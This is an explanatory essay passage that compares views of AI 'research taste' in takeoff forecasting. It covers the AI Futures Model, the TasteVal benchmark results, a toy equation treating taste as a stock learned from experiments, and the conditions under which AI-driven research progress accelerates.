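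Alternatively, the modelers could define effective compute as capability at whatever level of effort a company uses. Longer thinking would then raise both effective compute and taste. But effective compute would no longer equal training compute multiplied by software efficiency, because a company could increase it without training a new model or discovering anything.

### Coding and taste as one spectrum

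Kwa suggested, in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, that coding and research taste might be two ends of a continuous spectrum from small-scale to large-scale tasks. At the small end, an engineer fixes a bug in ten minutes and knows immediately whether the fix worked. Finding out why a training run keeps failing might take a week and several experiments. Choosing a new approach to training might take a year, and the researcher may wait months to learn whether the choice was good. All three tasks involve deciding what to try and interpreting what happens, but the larger ones require more of these decisions and have slower feedback.

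One of Kokotajlo and Lifland's cases fits this idea. They imagined that learning to do research might take larger teams of AI agents working on projects that last years from the agents' point of view, while coding takes medium-sized projects that last months. Another commenter on the December post asked what AI can't do in research. Proposing a new architecture, for example, seems to depend on knowledge and reasoning, both of which are improving.

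If Kwa is right, a separate slope for taste makes the model too flexible. An AI's progress on longer coding projects would also show how soon it will have good research taste. The modelers could replace their two correlated settings with one, which would eliminate the simulations where coding and taste improve at very different rates.

TasteVal doesn't directly test whether one AI can be a better coder than another and have worse taste. Its fixed Coder lets researchers measure taste without measuring coding, but the best coders among the models might still always have the best taste. GPT-5.4 had a multiplier of 0.21, lower than the older GPT-5.2's 0.28, although GPT-5.4 ran at a higher reasoning setting. The intervals around these figures overlap too much for this to count as a counterexample.

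The spectrum could also explain why AI matches experts on TasteVal while people still set research agendas. TasteVal gives a model 40 hours of chip time and a score to improve, so its tasks are much smaller than a year-long research program. On this view, AI would reach expert level on increasingly large research problems rather than acquiring research taste all at once.

### Taste as something learned from experiments

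A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* objected that the modelers seemed to treat taste as a "generic competence". The commenter described it as a learned sense of which experiments will be informative. Researchers build it by running experiments or by learning from others who have. It also goes out of date. Someone who learned which training methods help a small model may guess badly about a model a thousand times larger.

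On this view, taste is a stock, like the water in a leaking tub. Experiments add to it, and progress in the field makes part of it obsolete. Here is a toy equation that illustrates the idea. It is not part of the AI Futures Model, and nobody has fitted it to data:

dT/dt = a × X − d × g × T

T is a lab's taste and X is the number of experiments it runs per year. Each experiment adds an amount a to the lab's taste. The growth rate g is the number of times software efficiency doubles per year, and each doubling makes a share d of the lab's taste obsolete.

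Suppose each experiment adds 0.001 to a lab's taste, software efficiency doubles three times a year, and each doubling makes 20% of taste obsolete. A lab that runs 1,200 experiments a year gains 1.2 and loses 0.6 times its current taste. Its taste settles at 2, where gains and losses are equal. If software efficiency started doubling 30 times a year and the number of experiments stayed the same, taste would fall toward 0.2.

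Textbooks and interviews with experts could give an AI a large initial stock of research taste, but the commenter pointed out that they don't provide a continuing supply. How long this head start lasts depends on how quickly the field changes and how well old lessons apply to new problems.

Another commenter asked whether the AI Futures Model includes a similar effect for people. Coding agents let researchers run more experiments and get feedback sooner, so their taste should improve faster. The model doesn't include this effect. It holds the distribution of human taste fixed and makes AI taste depend only on effective compute.

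TasteVal provides some evidence that AI has more than a head start. If a model began with an advantage worth ten hours of experiments and then learned at the expert's pace, its multiplier would be 2 after ten hours but only 1.25 after 40. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if runs had ended earlier, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 at every time limit from 10 to 40 hours. Its advantage therefore looks like a steady gain from each hour of compute, which is how the AI Futures Model treats taste.

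This result doesn't refute the stock view, because almost none of the model's knowledge becomes obsolete during a 40-hour run. A better test would measure how much worse an AI's taste is on methods invented after its training, and how many experiments it needs to recover.

### Two labs with the same effective compute

These views disagree about labs with different research histories. Imagine two labs whose AIs have the same effective compute and are equally good at coding. The labs also own the same number of chips. Lab A discovered most of its training methods itself and has run 1,200 experiments a year for many years. Lab B has run 300 a year and took most of its methods from published papers. With the numbers from the toy equation, their taste compares as follows:

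| View | Taste of the two labs | How lab B could improve |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | Equal | Increase effective compute |
| Coding and taste are one spectrum | Equal | Train AI that can handle larger tasks |
| Taste is a stock | 2 for lab A, 0.5 for lab B | Run more experiments or learn more from each |

If both labs now run the same number of experiments per year, the AI Futures Model forecasts the same research effort for both. In the stock view, lab A at first gets four times as much from its experiments as lab B does, and the difference shrinks as lab B catches up. At 1,200 experiments a year, lab B's taste would reach about 1.2 after one year and 1.5 after two.

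A defender of effective compute could deny that the two labs have equal effective compute. If lab A trained its AI on the records of its own experiments, the AI would do better on a broad test that included research, so its effective compute would be higher. Lab B could also get much of the same taste at once by licensing lab A's AI, whereas it couldn't license a human scientist's experience. The example is a problem for effective compute only if lab A's advantage doesn't show up in the test used to measure effective compute.

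Both labs' AIs could easily get the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and still make very different choices about next month's research. General benchmarks mostly consist of questions with known answers, while lab A's advantage concerns experiments that nobody has run. Comparing equally scored AIs from different companies would show how often this happens.

### Can one quantity still feed on itself?

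In the AI Futures Model, once a company has automated its research and its supply of chips is fixed, one equation for software efficiency describes the whole feedback loop. Research taste affects how strongly gains in software efficiency speed up further gains, but it doesn't add a second quantity to track.

The argument needs evidence beyond a trend in general capability. Two forecasters can agree on how quickly effective compute is growing but disagree about whether growth will accelerate, because they use different slopes for taste. If coding and taste are on one spectrum, the forecasters can reduce this disagreement by studying how AI improves on longer tasks. Faster progress in coding would then also be direct evidence for a faster takeoff.

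*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also gives one quantity several effects. Its model has a single level of technology and two exponents. One sets how much more research AI does per unit of compute as technology improves, and the other sets how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. If the exponents were 1 and 0.5, a hundredfold improvement in technology would make each unit of compute do 100 times as much research and cut the human-only share to a tenth of its previous level. The human-only share never reaches zero in this model, so AI never fully automates research.

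If taste is a stock, one quantity is no longer enough. A modeler has to track both software efficiency and taste, because a lab's past experiments affect what it can discover next. The toy equation also changes the condition for acceleration. Suppose a lab's research moves the whole field, so that software efficiency grows at the rate

g = c × T × X

where c gets smaller as new ideas become harder to find. Substituting this into the toy equation gives

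dT/dt = X × (a − d × c × T²)

Taste stops changing when T = √(a / (d × c)). The number of experiments, X, doesn't appear in this formula because if the lab doubles its experiments, it learns twice as much, but the field also changes twice as fast and makes old lessons obsolete sooner. More experiments still speed up research directly, but they don't improve taste in the long run. To double its taste at a given c, the lab has to learn four times as much from each experiment.

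Better AI might do that. Suppose the amount learned per experiment grows as S^n, where S is software efficiency, and c falls as S^(−β), as in the law of diminishing returns. With a fixed number of experiments, the growth rate of software efficiency then changes as

S^((n−β)/2)

In the toy equation, progress accelerates only if n, which measures how quickly AI gets better at learning from experiments, is larger than β. The AI Futures Model has the same threshold, but with how quickly AI's taste improves in place of n. The exact threshold depends on assuming that every experiment adds the same amount of taste.

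These two rates could differ greatly. The commenter who proposed the stock view expected research on effective compute to have different returns from research on sample efficiency, which is how much an AI learns from each example. One reason was that improvements in effective compute are easier to verify. A company could therefore make its AI much cheaper to train without making it much better at learning from new experiments. TasteVal's trend doesn't measure n, because it compares how well different models use a fixed amount of compute, not how much taste each model gains from its experiments.
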